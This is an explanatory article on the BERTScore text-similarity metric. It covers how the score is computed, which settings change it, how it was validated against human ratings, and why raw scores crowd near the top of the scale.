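# BERTScore: what it measures, why its raw values mislead, and how to estimate a realistic ceiling

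## Why texts are compared by embeddings, and what a similarity score is asked to show

BERTScore is an automatic measure of how similar two texts are. A language model turns each word or piece of a word in both texts into a list of numbers. A program then matches each item in one text with the closest item in the other and averages how close the matches are. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) proposed the measure to grade machine translations and image captions, and tested it on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems. The name comes from BERT, the main language model in the paper's experiments.

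Researchers have since applied BERTScore to exam answers, explanations, peer reviews and drafts of scientific papers. The result is usually a single figure, such as 0.87, which is not a mark out of one even though it looks like one. The problem that BERTScore was meant to solve helps explain why.

### Grading a text against a reference

The most trusted way to evaluate a translation system is to have people read its output. This is slow and expensive, and people have to repeat it for every new version of the system. The usual shortcut is reference-based evaluation. Someone prepares a good translation (the reference) once, and a program scores each system's output (the candidate) by how closely it resembles the reference.

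The shortcut assumes that the more similar a candidate is to the reference, the better it is, as Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, their survey of such measures. This is fairly safe for translation, because the source sentence fixes most of what a good translation has to convey, but much less safe for a question with many good answers. Developers usually defend a metric by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings on particular tasks and datasets. Oliva and colleagues found that these correlations often weaken or disappear when other researchers try the metric on other tasks or datasets.

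The two best-known older metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, count shared n-grams, which are sequences of one or more words. BLEU (2002), designed for translation, starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It computes this for sequences of usually one to four words, combines the results in a geometric mean and penalizes candidates that are too short. ROUGE (2004), designed for summaries, mostly measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate.

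Both metrics go wrong when a candidate says the right thing in other words. Zhang and colleagues give the reference "people like foreign cars" and two candidates, "people like visiting places abroad" and "consumers prefer imported cars". Any reader would pick the sentence about consumers. The counts favor the sentence about travel:

| Candidate | Share of its words found in the reference | Share of its word pairs found in the reference |
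|---|---|---|
| people like visiting places abroad | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| consumers prefer imported cars | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

BLEU computed on single words and word pairs gives the travel sentence √(2/5 × 1/4), or about 0.32, and gives the good paraphrase 0. ROUGE on single words also scores the travel sentence higher, because that sentence covers two of the reference's four words and the paraphrase covers one.

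One fix is to count synonyms and words with the same stem as matches. METEOR, another translation metric, does this with an external synonym lexicon and a table of paraphrases. But each language needs its own versions of these resources, and in 2019 only five languages had the full set. According to Zhang and colleagues, METEOR still gives the travel sentence the higher score in the car example.

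N-gram counts also change little when long phrases are reordered. If a candidate changes "A because B" to "B because A", and A and B are long phrases, nearly all the short word sequences stay the same. BLEU therefore falls only slightly, even though the candidate reverses cause and effect.

### Tokens, embeddings and the angle between them

Comparison by embeddings replaces the yes-or-no question of whether two words are identical with a question of degree. It takes three ingredients.

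A token is the unit of text that a language model processes. It can be a whole word, but rarer words are typically split into several tokens. An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model assigns to a token. Older methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe store one vector per word, so "pitch" has the same vector in a sentence about a singer as in one about a football ground. BERT and its successors compute contextual embeddings, which depend on the surrounding text, so the two uses of "pitch" get different vectors.

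The third ingredient is a way to compare vectors. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors **a** and **b**, it is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

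Suppose a toy model used only two numbers per token, and assigned (3, 4) to "foreign", (4, 3) to "imported" and (4, −3) to "visiting". Each vector has length 5, so the cosine between "foreign" and "imported" is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96, and the cosine between "foreign" and "visiting" is (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0. Cosine depends only on direction, so if "imported" were (8, 6), twice as long, its cosine with "foreign" would still be 0.96. An n-gram metric gives no credit for matching "foreign" with "imported", even though their vectors here are close to a perfect match.

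Real models use hundreds of numbers per token and learn them in training. BERT learned its vectors largely by predicting words hidden from it, so tokens that fit the same gaps in similar sentences tend to receive similar vectors. "Imported" ends up near "foreign" for this reason, but "hot" and "cold" also fit many of the same gaps and may end up close together too. Oliva and colleagues warn that two sentences with opposite meanings, differing only by a negation, may have similar representations. The cosine measures closeness in a space learned from usage, which often but not always matches closeness in meaning.

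There are two common ways to turn vectors into a score for whole texts. One compresses each text into a single sentence embedding and takes the cosine between the two. The other, used by BERTScore, keeps all the tokens and compares them one by one. People call both results "semantic similarity", but the numbers are not interchangeable. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) had language models write abstracts for bioengineering papers and compared them with the originals. The best similarity was 0.72, but it was computed from sentence embeddings, so it doesn't show whether a BERTScore of 0.72 would be good.

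### Four questions behind one number

People report a BERTScore to answer at least four different questions about their texts, and a pair of texts can pass on one and fail on another.

*Are the texts on the same topic?* "The city raised bus fares in March" and "Few of the city's buses run after midnight" are both about the local buses, but neither is evidence for the other.

Two texts can say the same thing, so that anyone who accepts one has to accept the other. "The city raised bus fares in March" and "In March the city put up the price of a bus ride" are related in this way. The car example illustrated the same relation, and Zhang and colleagues had it in mind when they described the goal of evaluation as semantic equivalence.

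*Is the candidate correct?* Correctness depends on the facts and the task, which a reference represents only in part. The candidate "The angles of a triangle add up to 360 degrees" differs from the reference "The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees" by only one number, but it is false. Conversely, if the task is to name a prime number between 10 and 20 and the reference is "11", the candidate "17" is different but also correct. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026), a survey for communications engineers, classes BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore as measures of preserved wording or meaning, and uses separate measures for whether the receiver completed the task. If a request to book a flight to Montreal tomorrow arrives as a well-formed sentence without the destination, the receiver cannot book the flight.

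Two texts can share an idea even when their topics differ and neither implies the other. For example, "Charge drivers more to enter the city center at rush hour, so that those who can wait will travel later" and "Raise electricity prices in the early evening, so that households run their washing machines at night" both propose a higher price at the peak to move demand away from it. This is the hardest relation to capture by matching tokens, and whether BERTScore registers it at all needs a separate test.

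The original experiments mainly concern whether two texts say the same thing. In translation and captioning, a candidate that says what a good reference says is also on topic and nearly always correct, so topic and correctness rarely need to be judged separately. Longer and freer texts require a separate judgment of each.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses BERTScore to compare explanations that models generate for their own decisions with explanations written by people. It treats similarity to the human version as a sign of how plausible users would find an explanation, and most of its variants built on the language model BART reach 0.909. However, a decision can have several plausible explanations, and a good one that differs from the human choice would score lower. *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2025) applies BERTScore to introductions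 of machine-learning papers, using the published introduction as the reference, although a competent writer could frame the same paper differently.

The mismatch is plainest when people use BERTScore on answers that are right or wrong. In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) gave four language models questions from Greek school and university entrance exams. They scored the longer answers with both BERTScore and an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade each answer against the official solution. In one arithmetic problem, two children have 27 candies between them, one gives some to the other, and the pupil must work out how many each had at first. The correct answer is 21 and 6, but one model answered 15 and 12, the amounts after the gift. This answer scored 0 with the judge and 0.71 with BERTScore. Kyriazi and colleagues attribute the 0.71 to the words and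 numbers that the answer shares with the official solution. Both 15 and 12 appear in that solution as intermediate results.

The averages show the same problem. On the university entrance questions, Llama-3.1-8B had an average BERTScore of 0.657 and the much larger Qwen3-32B had 0.639. The judge's averages were 0.31 and 0.75, so the two methods ranked the models in opposite order. Kyriazi and colleagues found that the judge gave a quarter of the marks to a wrong answer about Greek grammar, but leniency on that scale hardly explains a gap this large. BERTScore was a poor guide to correctness here even for ranking systems, though it had ranked translation systems well.

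### Why a score needs other scores beside it

Even if the question is settled, the number has no fixed meaning. A BERTScore can in principle lie anywhere from −1 to 1, but the scores from a given setup often fall in a narrow band near the top because of the geometry of the embeddings. When they do, calling 0.87 high doesn't distinguish it from most of that setup's other scores, including those for texts that have little to do with each other.

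*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading this can be. Five language models answered 11,528 questions from AskReddit, an online forum for open-ended questions, and the researchers compared each answer with the replies that people had posted, keeping the best match. The models' average scores ranged from 0.853 to 0.866. When the researchers shuffled the answers so that each question was paired with an answer to a different one, the average was about 0.842. In this setup, a score of 0.87 would be less than 0.03 above the average for answers to the wrong question.

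The top of the scale also has to be checked, because even a paraphrase with the same content can score well below 1. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models*, generated short profiles of scientists from their publications and compared them with the profiles on the scientists' own web pages. The better of their two methods scored 0.555. They also had a language model paraphrase the human-written profiles, and those paraphrases scored 0.851, so the distance from 0.555 to 1 overstates how much the generated profiles lack. To judge how good 0.555 is, one would also want the score of a different scientist's profile.

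Readers also cannot borrow comparison scores from another study, because the score depends on the language model, the language of the texts and any adjustment of the raw values. The 0.555 for two descriptions of the same person's research and the 0.842 for mismatched forum answers are therefore not on the same scale, and comparing them directly would wrongly suggest that the mismatched answers are more alike.

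So a score needs to be compared with at least two others from the same setup and task. The task floor is the score of texts that lack the wanted equivalence, and the practical ceiling is the score of texts that people accept as equivalent. The right floor depends on which of the four questions is being asked. *Do Methods Support the Claims?* (2026) compares human peer reviews with AI-written reviews of the same paper and of other papers, and the reviews of the same paper score higher in every case. This is good evidence that BERTScore is sensitive to which paper a review is about. But reviews of other papers differ in topic, so the comparison doesn't show whether the human and the AI raised the same objections. A floor for that question would have to come from reviews of the same paper that raise different objections.

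## How the score is computed, and what its validation showed

The arithmetic behind a BERTScore is short, but the setup involves several choices, most of them about the input vectors.

### From two texts to one number

Take a reference with m tokens and a candidate with n tokens.

1. The tokenizer of the chosen language model splits both texts into tokens.
2. The model reads each text separately and assigns a contextual embedding to every token. It also adds a marker at the start and end of each text, which the program leaves out of the comparison.
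3. The program scales every vector to length 1, so that the cosine similarity of two tokens is simply their inner product. It computes this for every pair of a reference token and a candidate token, which gives a matrix with m rows and n columns.
4. Greedy matching pairs each token with the most similar token of the other text, even if another token has already used it. For a reference token this is the largest number in its row, and for a candidate token the largest number in its column.
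5. The average of the row maxima is the recall, R. The average of the column maxima is the precision, P.
6. The harmonic mean of the two is F1, the figure that people usually mean by "the BERTScore".

With **x**ᵢ for the vectors of the reference and **y**ⱼ for those of the candidate, the formulas are:

R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ (**x**ᵢ · **y**ⱼ)

P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ (**x**ᵢ · **y**ⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference has three tokens, the candidate has two, and the cosines are these:

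| | Candidate token 1 | Candidate token 2 | Largest in row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Reference token 2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reference token 3 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Largest in column | 0.95 | 0.90 | |

Recall is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.90 and precision is (0.95 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.925. F1 is 2 × 0.925 × 0.90 / 1.825, or about 0.912. Swapping the two texts would swap recall and precision but leave F1 unchanged. For a whole test set, the program averages the scores of all the pairs.

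Reference token 3 has no counterpart of its own in this example, so its best match is candidate token 1, which is also the best match for reference token 1. This match still adds 0.85 to the numerator of the recall. If each candidate token could match only one reference token and an unmatched reference token counted as 0, the recall would be 1.85 / 3, or about 0.62. Greedy matching therefore penalizes omissions only lightly when the candidate contains a token similar to the missing one.

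The main alternative to greedy matching is optimal matching, which looks for the best overall assignment between the two sets of tokens. MoverScore, a metric that other researchers developed at about the same time, does this with Word Mover's Distance. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of matching on translations into English from seven languages, using the same BERT model for both, and found no consistent gain from optimal matching. For German, greedy matching correlated with human ratings at 0.680, against 0.655 and 0.661 for two versions of optimal matching. For Turkish, the better optimal version was ahead by 0.001. The comparison is probably less informative about longer texts, because a translation of one sentence seldom leaves out much.

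### The settings that change the number

The choice of language model matters most. Zhang and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, for English. They used a Chinese BERT for Chinese and a multilingual BERT for other languages. Their software supports about 130 models. In the documentation for *bert-score 0.3.13*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2023) recommend a newer model, DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI, as the one that agrees best with human ratings, but the default for English is still RoBERTa-large.

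Changing the model can move the score more than a real difference in quality does. In the original paper, one English-to-German translation system has a raw F1 of 0.867 with multilingual BERT, and one German-to-English system has 0.943 with RoBERTa-large. After rescaling, which sets each model's average for random sentence pairs to 0, the two systems have 0.656 and 0.664, so nearly all of the gap came from the model and the language.

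The second setting is the layer from which the program takes its vectors. A model like BERT processes a text in a series of layers, each of which produces a new vector for every token. For each model, Zhang and colleagues chose the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings of translations from WMT16, the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation. Intermediate layers did best, and agreement fell sharply in the last ones. The recommended layer is the 17th of 24 for RoBERTa-large, the 9th of 12 for the basic English BERT, and the 7th of 24 for XLNet-large. The default settings use these layers, which were selected for translated sentences, even when the texts being scored are exam answers or peer reviews.

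A user can also weight tokens by their rarity, so that a match on "the" counts for less than a match on "Serbia". The weight is the inverse document frequency, or idf. If M is the number of references in the test set, the weight of a token w is:

idf(w) = −log (number of references that contain w / M)

In a set of 1,000 references, a token that occurs in 500 of them gets a weight of 0.69 and a token that occurs in 5 gets 5.30, nearly eight times as much. Recall then becomes a weighted average:

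R = Σᵢ idf(xᵢ) maxⱼ (**x**ᵢ · **y**ⱼ) / Σᵢ idf(xᵢ)

If reference token 3 in the example above had a weight of 4 and the other two had a weight of 1, recall would fall from 0.90 to 0.875. Precision uses the same weights for the candidate's tokens. Because the weights come from the references, they are the same for every system tested on one dataset, but they change with the dataset. They are also unreliable when there are few references. With only one reference, every token in it has a weight of log 1 = 0, so recall becomes zero divided by zero. The software leaves idf off by default.

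When a candidate has several references, the program scores it against each and keeps the highest score. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of peer reviews written with language models, says this is standard practice because a candidate should get credit for matching any valid reference. But an extra reference can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. If a candidate scores 0.88 against its first reference and 0.91 against a second, adding the second raises its result by 0.03. Scores based on five references per item therefore tend to be higher than scores based on one.

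BERT and RoBERTa can process at most 512 tokens, including the start and end markers, so the program cuts off everything after the first 510 tokens of each text. For two reports of 2,000 tokens each, it ignores almost three quarters of the text. If the reports had the same first 510 tokens, they would get a perfect score even if their conclusions were opposite.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the score can also change with the version of the library that runs the model, with which of two implementations of the same tokenizer is used, and, for RoBERTa, with stray double spaces in the text. They ask users to publish the code that the program prints with every result, such as "roberta-large_L17_no-idf_version=0.3.0(hug_trans=2.3.0)". The code records the model, the layer, the use of idf and the software versions, and has a suffix if the scores are rescaled. It doesn't record the number of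 references or how many texts the program cut short.

Hugging Face's *Metric Card for BERT Score*, which documents another widely used version, has an example in which "hello world" and "goodnight moon" score 0.74. The example loads a small model called DistilBERT, but the code printed with the result names the basic BERT, so a reader can't be sure which model produced the score. *FindLink* (2026), a study of how models assess scientific connections, sets a better example by specifying RoBERTa-base, layer 10, no idf, no rescaling and a limit of 512 tokens.

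### Reproducing the results

Other researchers can get almost the same results when the settings are fixed. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, re-ran the published experiments for BERTScore and three related metrics. On translations into English from seven languages, BERTScore's average correlation with human ratings was 0.354, compared with 0.353 in the original paper. The largest difference for any language was about 0.003, and the test script gave slightly different results from run to run.

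When Chen and colleagues gave BERTScore, MoverScore and a later metric, BaryScore, the same BERT model, MoverScore averaged 0.350 on this test and BaryScore 0.339, both slightly below BERTScore. Both metrics had been reported to outperform it. Chen and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to undocumented preprocessing and partly to papers that reported lower scores for competing metrics than those metrics could achieve. The code for the fourth metric, SentSim, compared its scores with the wrong column of the data file, which held a translation model's confidence instead of the human ratings.

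The study also varied the preprocessing and measured how this changed agreement with human ratings, not how it changed the scores themselves. Removing common words such as "the" and "of" mostly reduced agreement, and in English and Chinese it affected BERTScore's agreement much more than MoverScore's. The choice of texts for the idf weights made little difference to BERTScore's agreement.

### The original tests

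The main test used data from WMT18, the 2018 edition of the conference. It covered 149 translation systems and 14 language pairs, with English on one side and Czech, German, Estonian, Finnish, Russian, Turkish or Chinese on the other. Zhang and colleagues measured, at two levels, how well BERTScore and other metrics agreed with human ratings of the translations.

At the segment level, where a segment is usually one sentence, they used Kendall's τ. This looks at pairs of translations that people ranked one above the other. It is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the same order minus the share that it puts in the opposite order, so 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For translations into English the results were:

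| Source language | BLEU | RUSE | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.233 | 0.347 | 0.404 |
| German | 0.415 | 0.498 | 0.550 |
| Estonian | 0.285 | 0.368 | 0.397 |
| Finnish | 0.154 | 0.273 | 0.296 |
| Russian | 0.228 | 0.311 | 0.353 |
| Turkish | 0.145 | 0.259 | 0.292 |
| Chinese | 0.178 | 0.218 | 0.264 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.404 means the metric ordered about 70% of the pairs as people did, and 0.233 means about 62%. BERTScore scored higher than BLEU in every row. It also scored higher than RUSE, a metric trained on human ratings from earlier years, although BERTScore uses ratings only to choose the layer. Still, it misordered roughly three in ten of the Czech pairs, so it was far from reliable for scoring single sentences.

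At the system level, each system gets one average score, and averaging cancels most of the noise. Zhang and colleagues used Pearson's correlation here, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For Czech to English, BLEU's correlation was already 0.970, which left little room for improvement, and BERTScore's was 0.990. The exception was Turkish to English, where BERTScore's F1 had a correlation of 0.499 and its recall only 0.054, compared with 0.657 for BLEU. That comparison involved just five systems, few enough that one badly placed system can sharply lower the correlation.

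A more practical test was to pick the best system out of many. The researchers created 10,000 artificial systems by mixing sentences from the real ones' output. They drew 100 of these at random, checked whether the system with the highest metric score was also the one people rated highest, and repeated this 100,000 times. BERTScore identified the best system 82% of the time for German to English but only 17.5% of the time for Czech to English. The corresponding figures for BLEU were 80% and 13%.

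The second dataset came from the COCO 2015 Captioning Challenge, in which twelve systems had written captions for photographs. Each photograph had about five reference captions. The human standard was the percentage of a system's captions that people judged to be at least as good as a human caption. The correlations across the twelve systems were:

| Metric | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.019 |
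| METEOR | 0.606 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.105 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.322 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.888 |
| BERTScore recall with idf | 0.917 |
| LEIC (trained on COCO, also sees the photograph) | 0.939 |

On image captioning, recall with idf weighting came close to a metric built for that task. F1, which Zhang and colleagues recommend for translation, did worse than METEOR.

### Why recall and precision can diverge

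All the BERTScore rows in the caption table come from the same kind of matrix, but they differ in which text's tokens they average over. Recall averages over the reference's tokens, so it falls when the candidate leaves something out. Precision averages over the candidate's tokens, so it falls when the candidate adds something the reference doesn't contain, even if the addition is true.

In translation the two usually move together, because a good candidate has about the same content and length as the reference. A caption writer has more freedom. Suppose the reference describes a man in a red jacket skiing down a steep slope in ten tokens. A brief caption, "a man skis", repeats only part of this but adds nothing. A fuller caption covers nearly all of it and also mentions a wooden hut that is in the photograph but not in the reference. With invented but plausible values, the scores could be:

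| Caption | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.903 |
| Fuller | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.910 |

The brief caption scores higher on precision, the fuller one scores higher on recall, and their F1 scores are nearly equal. If people prefer captions that mention what matters in the picture, recall will match their preferences and precision may not. This probably happened in the COCO data, though twelve systems is a small sample. The gain from idf weighting also fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that people care more about content words.

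Zhang and colleagues found further support for this reading in a dataset of shortened texts that people had rated separately for meaning and grammar. Recall correlated at 0.64 with the meaning ratings and 0.29 with the grammar ratings, while precision correlated at 0.36 and 0.47. Recall is therefore more useful for checking whether a summary kept the content, and precision for checking whether it added unsupported material, because F1 alone can hide both problems.

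### What a correlation cannot validate

These tests all measure whether BERTScore puts outputs for one task in the right order or spaces them in proportion to the human ratings. Even a perfect result wouldn't show whether a particular score, such as 0.9, is good. Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the scores, and Pearson's correlation doesn't change when the whole scale is shifted or stretched. If every BERTScore s in the WMT18 data were replaced with 0.8 + 0.2s, a score of 0.5 would become 0.9, but each correlation would stay the same.

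Recent results show the same gap between how BERTScore ranks systems and the values it gives them. *What Comes Next?* (2026) tested 32 configurations of models that continue a story, and scored their text with BERTScore and with a panel of three LLM judges. The two methods agreed fairly well on the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.704, but their Pearson correlation was lower, at 0.538. On a scale from 0 to 10, the judges' scores ran from 3.30 to 9.39 and BERTScore's from 8.02 to 9.08. Even the lowest BERTScore therefore looks respectable, although the judges thought some of the texts were poor.

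Kyriazi and colleagues found a similar compression in the Greek exams described earlier. Their average BERTScores were all between 64% and 71%, whichever model wrote the answers.

### Where BERTScore stands now

The results from 2018 data are dated, because the competing metrics were mostly n-gram counts and translation systems have improved a great deal since. By 2021, metrics trained on human ratings had overtaken BERTScore. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi et al., 2021) measured how often each metric ranked two translation systems in the same order as human raters did. Across 3,344 pairs of systems, BERTScore matched the human ranking in 78.3% of cases, BLEU in 74.6%, and COMET, a trained metric, in 83.4%. On transcripts of parliamentary discussions, counting only pairs with a clear human preference, BERTScore matched it in 71.8% of cases and COMET in 93.6%. The paper recommended COMET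 as the main metric.

The picture changed unexpectedly in 2025. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared dozens of metrics and LLM judges. Their BERTScore used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, and F1 without idf. The averages over the 14 language pairs with references were:

| Metric | Segment level | System level |
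|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 (embeddings with idf weights) | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF (shared character sequences) | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| Sentinel-cand (sees only the candidate) | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 as LLM judge | 0.489 | 0.849 |

The segment-level figure is roughly the share of translation pairs on which the metric and the human rater agree about which translation is better or whether the two tie. The system-level figure measures agreement about which of two systems is better and takes into account how certain the difference is. Neither figure is on the same scale as the 2018 τ values.

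BERTScore was in the third-best group at the segment level and the sixth-best at the system level. At the segment level, a metric that counts shared letters did just as well, and one that uses neither the source nor the reference was only 0.06 behind. Lavie and colleagues call the segment-level result surprising. They suggest that harder source texts, longer segments, fewer segments per language and a wider range of languages may have contributed, and that the question needs more analysis.

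Lavie and colleagues found one reason for COMET's weak system-level results. Developers now tune some translation systems to score well on metrics like COMET, which makes the metrics less informative about those systems. When the researchers left out the systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and BERTScore fell from 0.770 to 0.764. BERTScore had an advantage partly because few developers still optimize for it.

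BERTScore also depends heavily on the quality of the reference. Its system-level agreement was 0.148 lower for language pairs with weak references than for those with excellent ones. For GPT-4.1, which did not use references, the drop was 0.030.

In the same study, a gap of 0.0029 between two translation systems' average BERTScores gave 80% confidence that the gap was statistically significant, meaning it was unlikely to result from the choice of sentences. For 80% confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference, the gap had to be 0.014, almost five times as large. Two systems can therefore differ reliably in BERTScore without people noticing a difference. The thresholds apply to this model and these translations, and Lavie and colleagues stress that they don't replace significance tests or human evaluation.

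Opinion on BERTScore in 2026 is divided. *Syntax as a Rosetta Stone* (2026), a study of translation from Coptic, adopted BERTScore F1 as its main metric because of the 2025 results, although those results included no language pair with Coptic. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of how metrics behave when references are worse than the translations, describes BERTScore as superseded on the WMT24 task but still widely used to compare systems. WMT (2026) listed it among the planned baselines for this year's comparison, along with COMET-22, YiSi-1 and several large language models. The references for that comparison are machine translations that people edited or a program selected, which could matter because BERTScore is so sensitive to reference quality.

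Outside translation, how well BERTScore agrees with human judgments depends on the task. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) reports a respectable rank correlation of 0.676 between the two for texts about insurance claims, though an LLM judge agreed with people more consistently. On answers to statistics problems, *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) found that no traditional metric, including BERTScore, came close to LLM judges in agreement with human scores.

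### What newer encoders change

An encoder is a language model, such as BERT, that turns a text into vectors. Replacing the encoder is the simplest way to update BERTScore, because the matching and averaging can stay the same. It also seems to be more effective than refining the matching. Chen and colleagues found that MoverScore and BERTScore had the same average correlation, 0.718, on one set of translations when both used the basic BERT. MoverScore rose to 0.737 with a BERT further trained on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The DeBERTa model that BERTScore's developers recommend has had the same kind of training.

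The package modern_bert_score updates BERTScore to use ModernBERT, an encoder that can read up to 8,192 tokens, so it no longer has to truncate most documents. It computes recall, precision and F1 with the formulas given above, but uses different layers. Its model names indicate layer 12 for the base version of ModernBERT and layer 19 for the large one. The package accepts only one reference per candidate, so a user with several references has to score the candidate against each one and take the maximum.

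Changing the encoder also changes the scale of the scores. The package includes separate rescaling baselines for some models. With any other model, rescaling stops with an error unless the user supplies a baseline.

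## Why raw scores crowd near the top, and what rescaling does

Raw BERTScores computed with RoBERTa-large, the default model for English, often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note Zhang, Kishore and Wu published with their software. Random pairs of English sentences average about 0.83 in the same setup. The scores a user is likely to see therefore take up less than a tenth of the scale from −1 to 1.

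After users pointed this out, Zhang and colleagues added an option to rescale the scores. They conceded in the release notes that "the numerical scores of good and bad examples are very similar", even though the metric ranks the examples correctly. In the original paper, they had suggested that the geometry of the embeddings might be responsible, but they didn't test this. Other researchers' measurements support the suggestion. Greedy matching also pushes the scores up.

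### Embeddings that point the same way

If a model's embeddings pointed in all directions equally, the cosine between two random tokens would average 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, tested this for the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 by drawing 1,000 random words from different sentences for each layer and averaging the cosines between them. The average was above 0 in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which doesn't use context. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the last layer, where almost any two words would look like synonyms.

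This tendency of embeddings to point in similar directions is called anisotropy. To see how it can arise, suppose a model assigned (3, 1, 0) to "bus" and (3, 0, 1) to "violin", and that the first number was 3 for every token. Both vectors have length √10, so their cosine is (3×3 + 1×0 + 0×1) / 10 = 0.9. Without the first number, it would be 0.

Anisotropy changes what a given cosine means. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose vectors in two different contexts have a cosine of 0.95. If random pairs of words have an average cosine of 0, the model hardly distinguishes the two uses, but if that average is 0.99, the two uses are less alike than two words picked at random. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's average for random words before interpreting any similarity, and BERTScore rescaling is based on the same idea.

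### A few dimensions supply most of the cosine

An embedding from a base-size model such as BERT-base has 768 numbers, or dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) asked in *All Bark and No Bite* whether all of them contribute to the high cosines. The cosine of **u** and **v** is a sum with one term for each dimension, uᵢvᵢ / (|**u**| |**v**|).

They ran Wikipedia text through four models and drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens. For each layer, they averaged each dimension's term in the cosine over the pairs, then divided it by the average cosine to get that dimension's share. They then removed the dimensions with the largest shares, recomputed the cosines and correlated them with the original values. The squared correlation, r², measures how much of the variation in cosine remains. An r² near 1 means the remaining dimensions still produce much the same pattern of similar and dissimilar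 pairs, while a value near 0 means the pattern depended on the removed dimensions.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of top dimension | Share of top three | r² without top dimension | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 9 | 0.380 | 74% | 75% | 0.219 | 0.220 |
| RoBERTa, layer 10 | 0.689 | 70% | 95% | 0.575 | 0.281 |
| XLNet, layer 5 | 0.177 | 70% | 71% | 0.903 | 0.896 |
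| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% | 0.998 | 0.993 |

The first three rows show the layers that BERTScore uses by default for base-size versions of these models. In RoBERTa's layer 10, three of the 768 dimensions account for 95% of the average cosine, and only 28% of the variation remains without them. Word2Vec's fixed word vectors don't depend on a few dimensions in this way.

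A dimension can supply much of the average cosine without causing much of the variation between pairs. In XLNet's layer 5, one dimension supplies 70% of the average, yet removing it hardly changes which pairs are similar, because it adds roughly the same amount to every cosine. In BERT's layer 9, the top dimension supplies about the same share, but removing it eliminates most of the variation, so it must add much more to some cosines than to others. Rescaling can correct for the nearly constant amount added in XLNet, but not for the uneven amounts added in BERT.

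Timkey and van Schijndel call these "rogue dimensions" and doubt that they carry much meaning. The dimensions' values depend strongly on whether a token is a full stop or comes first in the input. Setting them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' word predictions. In BERT, the mismatch between their effect on similarity and their effect on predictions was smaller. BERTScore leaves out the start marker but keeps full stops. Idf weighting would reduce the influence of full stops.

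The study covers only base-size models, so it doesn't directly measure BERTScore's default setup for English, which uses layer 17 of RoBERTa-large. The closest model it covers is RoBERTa-base, which has high average cosines in every layer after the input layer, from 0.442 to 0.745. RoBERTa-large probably has the same problem, but its dominant dimensions could have different shares and vary less.

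### Whether the average cosine measures anisotropy

In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) object to measuring anisotropy by average cosine, as most researchers do. In the mathematical sense, a set of vectors is isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, but the average cosine mostly reflects how far the center of the set lies from the origin.

Average cosine is an unreliable measure of isotropy, or how evenly points spread in all directions. In a round cloud far from the origin, the points spread evenly around their center, but they all lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, so their cosines are close to 1 and the cloud looks anisotropic. If the points instead lie on a straight line through the origin, half on each side, any two have a cosine of 1 or −1. The average is about 0, so the line looks isotropic even though its points use only one dimension.

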